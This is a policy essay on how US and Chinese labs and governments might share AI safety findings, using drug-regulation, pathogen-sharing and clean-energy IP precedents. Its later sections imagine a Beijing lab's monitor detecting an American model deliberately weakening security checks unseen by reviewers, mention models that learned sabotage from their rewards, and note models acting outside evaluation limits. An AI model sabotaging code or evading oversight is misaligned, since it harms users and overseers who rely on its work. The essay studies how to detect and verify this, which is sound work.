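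Forcing a company to transfer know-how works badly when the company wants the transfer to fail. A court can order it to provide 500 hours of an engineer's time, but cannot easily tell whether she has mentioned everything that matters. The court also needs power over the company, and a Chinese court could not make Moderna's staff in Massachusetts teach anyone. The Phase One agreement also bars both governments from pressuring each other's companies to transfer technology.

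So the popular conclusion is too strong. A government can force a company within its reach to teach others some of what it knows, and competent outsiders can work out much of the rest if they have enough time, though in an emergency they may not.

AI safety know-how should be easier to write down than vaccine know-how. A laboratory could hand over its training code, settings and logs, and the recipient could run exactly the same steps, without the differences in mixing equipment that can affect vaccine production at a new site. The recipient would still lack some judgement, such as how to recognise early that a training run is teaching a model to hide bad behaviour. It would also need enough advanced chips, which American export controls restrict.

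The comparison also fails in a more important way. Moderna risked losing sales if China learned to make its vaccine, but better Chinese vaccines would not have threatened the United States. RAND warned that more controllable Chinese AI might threaten it.

### Test data

Before a company can sell a new drug, it must give regulators trial results that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce. A competitor that could rely on those results to get its own version approved would save most of that money. Article 39.3 of TRIPS therefore requires governments to protect undisclosed test data on drugs and farm chemicals that contain new chemical entities. Governments must prevent "unfair commercial use" of the data. They must also keep the data secret unless disclosure is necessary to protect the public or they have taken steps to prevent unfair commercial use.

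China accepted this duty when it joined the World Trade Organization, but put it fully into practice only on 15 May 2026. Chinese regulators now give an innovative drug six years of protection, compared with five for a new drug in the United States and eight in the European Union, according to Greenberg Traurig's *China on the Move* (2026). During that time they will not approve a competing drug that relies on the protected data without the owner's consent, but competitors may run their own trials. The government can override the protection in a public health emergency.

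The Chinese rules give companies a reason not to publish their complete datasets, because doing so forfeits protection, whereas posting a summary of the results does not. The law firm therefore advises companies to treat disclosure decisions as a legal matter.

Europe has shown that regulators can publish most of this material and still protect the company that paid for it. Under a policy adopted in 2014, the European Medicines Agency posts the clinical reports it bases its decisions on. Companies can propose to black out commercially confidential passages, but the agency decides. Readers must agree not to use the reports to get a drug approved. In the policy's first year, the agency published about 1.3 million pages and accepted commercial redactions on roughly 0.01% of them. It suspended most publication at the end of 2018, when Brexit forced it to move from London, and resumed in 2023.

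The agency also releases documents on request. PTC Therapeutics, an American company, sued to stop the agency from giving another company a report on Translarna, a treatment for a muscle-wasting disease. PTC argued that the whole report should be presumed confidential. The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in January 2020, against the advice of its advocate general. The court held that a company must explain concretely how releasing particular passages would harm it.

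### Redacting an AI evaluation

The results of an AI evaluation resemble a clinical report, because both describe what a product does without explaining how to make it. If a regulator applied the *PTC* rule to AI, a developer could not withhold a whole evaluation as a trade secret and would have to justify each redaction to an outside party. Anthropic did not have to do this when it redacted METR's assessment of Anthropic's research, though METR was studying unpublished work rather than a finished product.

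European regulators also have leverage that AI evaluators lack, because a drug company that refuses to submit its data cannot sell the drug. American developers submit models to CAISI voluntarily and could stop cooperating if CAISI insisted on publishing.

Chinese-style data exclusivity would also do little for AI. It rewards a company for producing data that competitors would otherwise use to get approval, but neither country lets one developer put a model on sale by relying on another developer's safety tests. AI test questions also need to stay secret from the developer, whereas a manufacturer's knowledge of the trial protocol doesn't make its drug work better.

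### Confidentiality commitments between regulators

Some trial and inspection data is too sensitive to publish but useful to a foreign regulator. Until 1993 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no rule that distinguished giving a document to another regulator from releasing it to the public, so it shared nothing confidential. American laws on AI and cyber incidents have a similar gap today.

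The FDA now uses confidentiality commitments, in which foreign regulators promise in writing to protect the non-public information it gives them. FDA's *International Arrangements* explains that the agency must have a commitment before it shares such information, but that neither side ever has to share anything. An ordinary cooperation agreement cannot take the place of a commitment.

Trade secrets require more. According to the statute on GovInfo, the FDA's commissioner must personally certify that the foreign government has the authority and "demonstrated ability" to protect them. That government must promise not to disclose them unless the company agrees in writing or the United States declares a relevant public health emergency. Even then, the FDA can share them only for limited purposes:

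- It can share information about a factory inspection if the foreign regulator could otherwise obtain it and will use it only for civil regulation.
- It can share other information as part of an investigation, or to alert the foreign regulator that one may be needed, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a drug could cause serious harm or death.

The same law also lets the FDA withhold certain drug safety information that a foreign government has given it in confidence, even if someone files a freedom-of-information request. The protection lasts for the period stated in the agreement, or for up to three years if none is stated. The FDA cannot use it to withhold information from Congress or an American court.

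The European Union and the US Food and Drug Administration signed a confidentiality commitment covering trade secrets in August 2017, which lets them rely more on each other's factory inspections, according to PharmTech. They had exchanged less sensitive information since 2003, so reaching that level of trust took about fourteen years.

### China's position

China appears to have no confidentiality commitment with the FDA. In February 2022, FDA's *Confidentiality Commitments* listed Brazil, Mexico, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and, for some food only, India, but not China. FDA's *China Office* lists six arrangements with Chinese authorities from 2007 to 2017, none of which is a confidentiality commitment.

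Chinese law would not obviously prevent such an arrangement. According to Chambers' *Life Sciences 2025* (2025), officials who review medical devices must keep companies' commercial secrets unless the owner consents or secrecy would seriously harm the public interest. An American commissioner deciding whether to certify China would probably ask who could invoke the public-interest exception.

The drug safety agreement that the two countries signed in December 2007 is the closest existing model for their AI incident channel. According to the text published by the FDA, if either regulator determines that a shipment to the other country is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death, it must notify the other regulator in writing within 24 hours and give its reasons. Further details can follow as they become available. Chinese officials must also supply certain inspection reports within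 30 days of a request. The first phase of closer cooperation would cover products named in the agreement, such as glycerin and glucose test strips.

The agreement faced a test almost immediately, in early 2008, when American patients had severe reactions to heparin, a blood thinner. Officials linked the drug to dozens of deaths and traced a contaminant to ingredients from China. Heparin was not on the list of priority products. Neither country's regulator had inspected the Chinese factory that supplied the main American seller, and Chinese officials disputed that the contaminant had caused the deaths. The duty to report within 24 hours applied only once someone had made a determination.

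The AI channel could fail in the same way if each side had to report only incidents its officials had already classified as serious. It would be safer to require a first notice when a company reports a suspected loss of control, and to classify the incident later. The first notice would not need a confidentiality commitment, but an exchange of logs or training details probably would.

CAISI might borrow the FDA's whole arrangement, with its narrow purposes, written promise and certification. But drug regulators on both sides mostly want a file for the same reason, to keep bad products away from patients. An intelligence agency might also want an AI log, and a promise to use it only for civil regulation would be very hard to check.

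### Common formats without shared secrets

China has made more progress through the International Council for Harmonisation, in which regulators and drug companies write common technical guidelines. Its regulator joined in June 2017 and won a seat on the management committee a year later. It has since adopted the council's common format for drug applications and its standards for reporting side effects, so a company can submit much of the same file to Chinese and American regulators.

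China's revised drug regulations expressly accept foreign trial data that meets Chinese requirements. Greenberg Traurig reports that in July 2026 Chinese regulators, relying largely on global trials, became the first in the world to approve Orzeyful, a narcolepsy drug from the Japanese company Takeda. American regulators approved it two weeks later.

Membership has not made the regulators accept each other's judgements. In 2022 the FDA declined to approve sintilimab, a cancer drug that Eli Lilly had licensed from the Chinese company Innovent, because the main trial had taken place only in China. The council also does not give the FDA permission to send trade secrets to Beijing. Drug companies submit their files to each regulator themselves, and each regulator keeps them confidential under its own country's law.

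Pharmaceutical licensing could be the most useful precedent for AI evaluations. If CAISI and a Chinese institute agreed on how to report a test, a developer could give both of them the same report, and neither government would have to trust the other with a company's secrets. A drug company submits to regulators in both countries because it wants to sell in both markets. OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell their models in mainland China, so they would have little reason to submit anything there. Chinese developers whose models Americans use would have more reason to submit reports to both institutes.

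### Virus samples and what they are worth

A country may also refuse to share health data because it expects to get nothing back. In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the WHO's laboratories after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine. Indonesia had supplied the virus freely but feared it could not afford the vaccine.

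The settlement took four years to negotiate. Under a framework adopted in 2011, countries share flu viruses with pandemic potential, and manufacturers that use the WHO's laboratory network together contribute $28 million a year. Companies that receive the viruses also promise benefits such as reserving some of their vaccine for the WHO. Sharing remained political. In 2018 The New York Times reported that China had withheld samples of another bird flu, H7N9, from American researchers for more than a year.

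The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO members adopted in May 2025, would extend a similar bargain to other pathogens. Participating manufacturers would aim to provide 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produce during a pandemic, donating at least half of that share. But countries cannot sign the agreement until they have agreed on an annex covering access to pathogens and the sharing of benefits. The United States left the WHO in January 2026 and is not part of the agreement.

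In September 2026, almost all the regional blocs that spoke at the start of a round of WHO negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) called for contracts with drug companies, according to *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026). *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reported that negotiators had still not agreed which pathogens to cover or what kinds of laboratories and databases would take part. After two more weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador described substantial progress on both access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). Members now aim to finish the PABS annex to the Pandemic Agreement by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

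Some campaigners for cheaper medicines think the bargain itself is a mistake. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, argues that withholding pathogen data slows the scientists who need it and gives countries little leverage, because companies can often get the same pathogen elsewhere. He would attach the obligations to the approval and sale of the finished product, where governments have real power over manufacturers.

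China could make a similar demand over AI by offering incident data only in return for safeguards, chips or access to American models. Love's objection would be stronger here, since an AI agent can spread across networks in hours and a warning delayed by bargaining may be useless. His alternative would work better for the United States, which could require Chinese developers to report incidents as a condition of selling to Americans. China could not impose the same condition on American laboratories that do not sell there.

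## Agreeing on intellectual property before sharing

American and Chinese laboratories might have less reason to withhold safety work if they agreed on who owned what before exchanging it. The two governments have tried this in other fields. Participants in their most ambitious programme, on clean energy, mostly liked its ownership rules and shared some useful test data. But in nearly every project, the American side contributed none of the technology it already owned.

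### The Science and Technology Agreement

President Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the Science and Technology Agreement on 31 January 1979, weeks after their countries established diplomatic relations. The agreement sets general rules for joint research, and government agencies fill in the details in about 70 protocols and sub-agreements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024).

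The original text, reproduced in USC US-China Institute's *U.S.-China Agreement on Scientific and Technological Exchange* (1979), barely mentions intellectual property. Article 5 leaves the subject to the detailed accords. Article 8 lets participants share their results with scientists worldwide unless an accord provides otherwise. DeMarco (2024) recounts in *From Collaboration to Controversy* that American negotiators had wanted more, but the Chinese side objected that Chinese law offered no basis for it. China did not pass a patent law until 1984.

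The governments later added an annex on intellectual property and rewrote it in 2018. An excerpt appears in the U.S. Department of State's *Intellectual Property Amendment to U.S.-China Science and Technology Protocol* (2018). Each government must ensure that the other side's participants can obtain the rights the annex gives them, and must keep its own technology import rules from interfering. Each also receives a free, permanent, worldwide licence to translate and distribute articles and reports that come directly from the cooperation. The annex mostly leaves ownership of joint inventions to negotiation, according to China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025).

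The clause on importing technology addressed an old conflict between the Agreement and a Chinese regulation. The Agreement called for fair sharing of joint inventions, but the regulation gave any improvement to imported technology to whoever made it, usually the Chinese partner. The State Council, China's cabinet, had issued the regulation, so it outranked an agreement that a ministry had negotiated. China revised the regulation in March 2019, after the United States complained to the World Trade Organization. An AI safety agreement could have the same problem if the Chinese body that signed it had no power over the regulators of data and exports.

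American critics say China gained more from the Agreement. The Congressional Research Service reports that in 2017 US patent officials identified more than 400 Chinese patents tied to projects under the Agreement that had brought the United States no commercial benefit. That number suggests that American agencies had not kept track of what the projects produced. It does not by itself show theft, since Chinese participants may have made many of the inventions themselves.

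The Agreement lapsed in August 2024, and that December the governments renewed a much narrower version for five years. It now covers only basic research between governments, on subjects such as earthquake data, according to a State Department official quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). It excludes private companies. The new text adds rules on managing data but, according to China IPR, omits any exchange of information about resulting patents, so the American side will still struggle to learn who profits.

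The State Department said that the Agreement "does not facilitate the development of critical and emerging technologies". *Renewed US-China science pact advances cooperation, despite tech wars* (Zhang, 2024) and the state-run Beijing Review both describe AI as excluded, though a lawyer might argue that testing a model for hidden faults is not developing one. Even if that argument succeeded, the Agreement would not protect a private laboratory, so joint AI safety work needs its own terms.

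### The Clean Energy Research Center

The best evidence on whether such terms work comes from the US–China Clean Energy Research Center. The two governments founded it in November 2009 to develop cleaner coal technology, cleaner vehicles and more efficient buildings. It supported about 1,100 people, and each country paid its own researchers.

Each of the three research groups signed a technology management plan, a contract that set the rules on intellectual property. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Clean Energy Cooperation* (2014), a report to Congress, explains that participants kept everything they had owned before the project (their background intellectual property) and did not have to license it. Lewis (2014), in *Hearing on U.S.-China Clean Energy Cooperation*, describes the rules for new inventions and disputes:

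- If Americans and Chinese invented something together, they owned it together.
- If people from only one country made an invention in a joint project, they had to negotiate in good faith to license it to the other side, without exclusivity.
- Disputes that the participants could not settle went to international arbitration instead of a Chinese or American court.

Both governments endorsed the plans and paid for training in how to use them. Lewis, a professor at Georgetown University, considered the arbitration clause rare in joint research.

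The programme produced new intellectual property, but very little of it came from Americans and Chinese working together, according to *Managing intellectual property rights in cross-border clean energy collaboration* (Lewis, 2014). Many participants told Lewis that the plan had eased their worries, though few had tested it. By January 2013, Chinese participants in the vehicles group had filed 12 patents in China and 11 in the United States, while American participants had filed none in China. No group had filed a patent jointly, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission.

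The Commission blamed distrust of Chinese law, quoting Lewis's view that participants doubted anyone could enforce the plan in practice. But the research had been under way for only two years, and other causes probably contributed. In the coal group, the Americans cared most about capturing carbon and the Chinese about making power stations more efficient. In the vehicles group, American companies' membership fees paid only for work without Chinese collaborators. Lewis also observed that scientists with no legal training tend to avoid negotiating over intellectual property, even if that means losing a valuable project.

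Three years later, *U.S.-China Cooperation* (2016), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that American participants had shared background intellectual property with Chinese organisations in 3 of more than 80 projects. Eight of the 12 organisations that discussed the plan with the auditors had found it helpful, and one had used it to persuade a Chinese company to accept a non-exclusive licence. But several companies still thought it risky to share technology with any potential competitor, and three had extra worries about China. An agreement on ownership could reduce the worries about China, but the partners could still compete.

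Some American and Chinese members of the vehicles group did agree to exchange test data on how batteries wear out, which saved months of testing. Such data resembles the results of an AI safety evaluation, because both describe how a product behaves without explaining how to make it.

Nobody can know how much the participants would have shared without the plan, because no similar programme ran without one. The plan probably made companies more willing to join and to exchange data. It did little to persuade them to share their most valuable technology, so a similar agreement on AI would be more likely to produce shared test results than shared training methods.

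### A warning that is hard to prove

Suppose a laboratory in Beijing builds a monitor, a small model that reads another model's work and flags signs of deception. The laboratory runs it on a leading American model's work on several thousand programming tasks and concludes that the American model sometimes weakens a security check on purpose, in ways that human reviewers miss.

The laboratory taught the monitor what to look for by studying its own models, including some that had learned to sabotage code because of how it rewarded them. The records of those models' training runs are the best evidence that the monitor is accurate, but sharing them would also show the American developer how the laboratory trains its models.

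The laboratory could send only the suspicious transcripts. The developer's engineers would need no other proof if they could see the sabotage once someone pointed it out, or could make the model repeat it. The problem is harder when each transcript could be an ordinary mistake and only the pattern across thousands suggests sabotage.

The laboratory has another reason to keep quiet. American developers restrict the use of their models from China, so the laboratory probably broke the terms of service by collecting the transcripts, and its queries may have looked like distillation. Any agreement would therefore need a safe harbour, in which the developer promises not to take action over testing that follows agreed rules.

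The roles could easily be reversed next time, and an American laboratory might have the warning that is hard to prove. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3 both acted outside the intended limits of safety evaluations in 2026.

### Listing what each side owns

The Center's approach would be the simplest to copy. Before exchanging anything, each laboratory would list what it is bringing and keep the rights to it. The agreement would also settle who owns anything created later. Lewis's *A Better Approach to Intellectual Property?* suggests that the two countries explore using the model more widely in clean energy research.

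For AI, the agreement should also let either side use a safety finding to repair its models without paying. A list detailed enough to settle a dispute could reveal the secrets on it, so the laboratories could instead record a hash of each confidential file, the kind of digital fingerprint used in enclave testing. If a dispute arose, the owner could show an arbitrator the file and prove that it existed when the hash was recorded.

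The main objection is that protecting technology does not oblige anyone to share it, as the Center's record shows. The Beijing laboratory's warning would arrive without its proof, because the training records would be background property, which the laboratory could withhold.

### Promising not to enforce patents

Companies could also promise not to sue anyone who uses their patented safety methods. OpenAI has made a general promise of this kind, with broad exceptions. Anthropic, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and the biotechnology company Genentech went further in 2026 by founding a group whose members license patents on foundation models (large, general-purpose AI models) to each other, according to ip fray's *IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic among founders of first-ever patent licensing group* (2026). The article names no Chinese members. The licence excludes hardware, user applications and specialised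 uses of the models, MLex reports, so it might not cover a separate monitoring tool.

MBHB objects that a promise on a website is not a contract, that the company can withdraw it, and that it may not bind whoever buys the patents. A signed, irrevocable promise, like the FRAND promises in telecommunications, would be more reliable.

A reliable promise may still achieve little. Between 2008 and 2011, thirteen companies pledged 248 environmental patents to the Eco-Patent Commons for anyone to use for free. There is no evidence that the pledges spread the technology. When asked, later inventors who cited the patents did not know about the pledges, and the companies had offered little practical information beyond the patents.

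A patent promise would not help the Beijing laboratory prove its warning, because the training records are secret rather than patented. It would help later, if the laboratory patented the monitor in the United States and the American developer wanted to run it there.

### Confidentiality between governments

The Beijing laboratory could give its evidence to a Chinese government institute, which would pass it to CAISI under a written confidentiality commitment. CAISI would check the evidence and tell the American developer only what was wrong with its model. Medicines regulators use confidentiality commitments in a similar way.

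MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, want government experts to exchange methods of testing whether models help with biological or chemical weapons. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify arms control. Without a promise of secrecy, each government would probably share only methods it was willing to see published.

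Even with an agreement on intellectual property, a Chinese laboratory that shared its training records with CAISI would have to trust a rival government, and it has reason not to. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, argued that AI talks would help the United States understand Chinese vulnerabilities and, potentially, "how to exploit" them (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which runs the Entity List. If the records suggested that the laboratory had distilled American models, officials might feel bound to act on them.

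The finding would reach the other country if both governments wanted it to, but the laboratory would probably not volunteer its records. It would also have to show them to its own government, which might classify them.

### A neutral body

A body that neither government controls could hold the evidence and release only its conclusions. American aviation has had a similar domestic system since 1976, in which pilots can report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before passing the lessons on. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect the most powerful AI systems.

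In the Beijing case, the body could test the monitor without ever seeing the training records. The laboratory would submit the monitor itself, and the body would run it on its own computers. The American developer would supply 1,000 transcripts in which it had deliberately made a model sabotage code, mixed with 1,000 harmless ones that engineers had checked by hand. Suppose the monitor flags 920 of the sabotaged transcripts and 30 of the harmless ones, then flags 60 out of 1,000 ordinary transcripts from the American model. If x is the true share of sabotage among the ordinary transcripts, then

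0.92x + 0.03(1 − x) = 0.06

This gives an x of about 0.034, or 34 transcripts in 1,000. False alarms alone would have produced only about 30 flags, so the developer would have good reason to investigate.

The estimate depends on the planted sabotage resembling real sabotage. If real sabotage is subtler, the monitor will miss more of it, and the true share will be higher than estimated. If ordinary transcripts cause more false alarms than the hand-checked ones, the true share will be lower.

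A body that held secrets from both countries' best laboratories would be an obvious target for spies. Iran has accused the International Atomic Energy Agency of leaking its secrets, and an AI body would probably face similar accusations. The body could reduce the risk of theft and leaks by running the monitor in a secure enclave and deleting it afterwards. Chinese law may also be an obstacle. If the fault counts as an undisclosed flaw in a network product, China's vulnerability rules would bar the laboratory from telling a foreign testing body about it.

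If the two governments dealt with that obstacle, this arrangement would be the most likely to deliver both the finding and convincing evidence for it. Like an enclave, it makes a leak less likely instead of relying on a court to award compensation afterward.

### Joint red-teaming

In *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, Castro (2025) of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, proposes that the two countries hold joint red-teaming exercises to find flaws in advanced models. He would begin with shared tracking of incidents and flaws, and would hold the exercises under an academic or international framework with "strict intellectual property protections".

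He does not specify the protections. For example, each team could keep its tools on its own computers, both could own the findings, and the developer could have 90 days to fix a fault before anyone published it. An invitation to take part would also give the Beijing laboratory permission to use the American model, which the other terms do not provide.

Castro is too optimistic in writing that none of this requires trust. Both teams would learn how to break the model, and neither could be sure that the other would not use the attacks later. He cites as a precedent the cooperation between American and Soviet laboratories on nuclear safety and security, but much of the best-known work on securing nuclear material began after the Soviet Union collapsed. A better Cold War precedent is a 1988 experiment in which American and Soviet scientists measured each other's underground nuclear explosions.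 They could check the size of an explosion without needing to learn how the other side's bomb worked.

The developer would accept the Beijing finding if the laboratory's team could make the American model sabotage code repeatedly while the developer's engineers watched. If the fault appeared only as a pattern across thousands of tasks, a short exercise would probably not settle the argument, and the developer would ask for the laboratory's records again.

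### Who could cheat

| Term | How somebody could cheat | Who would know |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership lists | The developer copies the monitor's design, or the laboratory lists data that it distilled | Possibly nobody, unless an employee talks or the dated fingerprints contradict a claim |
| Patent promise | A company moves a patent to an affiliate, which then sues | Everyone, once the lawsuit begins |
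| Government confidentiality | Officials pass the training records to an intelligence agency or a domestic company | The officials; the laboratory might never find out |
| Neutral body | The developer supplies misleading transcripts, or a member of staff leaks the monitor | The body could catch the developer by collecting its own transcripts; a leak would be harder to trace |
| Joint red-teaming | The visiting team hides its best attacks, or the developer provides an unusually cautious model | The visitors could compare the model with the public version; the developer could not see hidden attacks |

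### Theft, enforcement and publication

Some Americans would oppose all of these terms because they seem to forgive past theft. If a Chinese laboratory lists a monitor that it built partly from Claude's answers, and an American company signs the list, the laboratory might later cite the signature as proof of ownership. The parties could prevent this by stating that listing a tool does not concede ownership of it. Congress might still see any such agreement as a reward for theft, and that objection is harder to answer. But refusing the warning would not recover what the developer had lost, and its model would still be sabotaging code.

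Others doubt that anyone could enforce the terms. Robert Atkinson, who heads the think tank where Castro works, asked in a comment on China IPR's article why the United States should bother with the Science and Technology Agreement if China's State Council was not serious about it. The Center's experience supports this doubt, since many companies held back even though its plan had government backing and an arbitration clause. This is a strong objection to ownership lists and promises between governments, where cheating is hard to detect. It matters less in a blind trial of the monitor, because the developer never receives the training records and so cannot misuse them.

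A third view, that laboratories need no special terms because they can simply publish, is right for most safety work. Publication avoids American export controls, and the Beijing laboratory could post its suspicious transcripts for anyone to examine. But a Chinese laboratory that publicly accused an American product of sabotage during a dispute over distillation, without its best evidence, would persuade few Americans. If the accusation was right, the laboratory would also reveal the fault to attackers before the developer had repaired it.

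Special terms are therefore useful mainly when a finding is urgent and its proof is secret. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how often that happens. Waiting for a case before negotiating would be risky because negotiations can be slow. According to the U.S.-China Clean Energy Research Center's *Intellectual Property*, the Center's technology management plan was not signed until September 2011, 22 months after the Center was founded. A short standard agreement for blind trials, with a safe harbour for the tester, would take less negotiation than a full plan and could be ready before anyone needed it.
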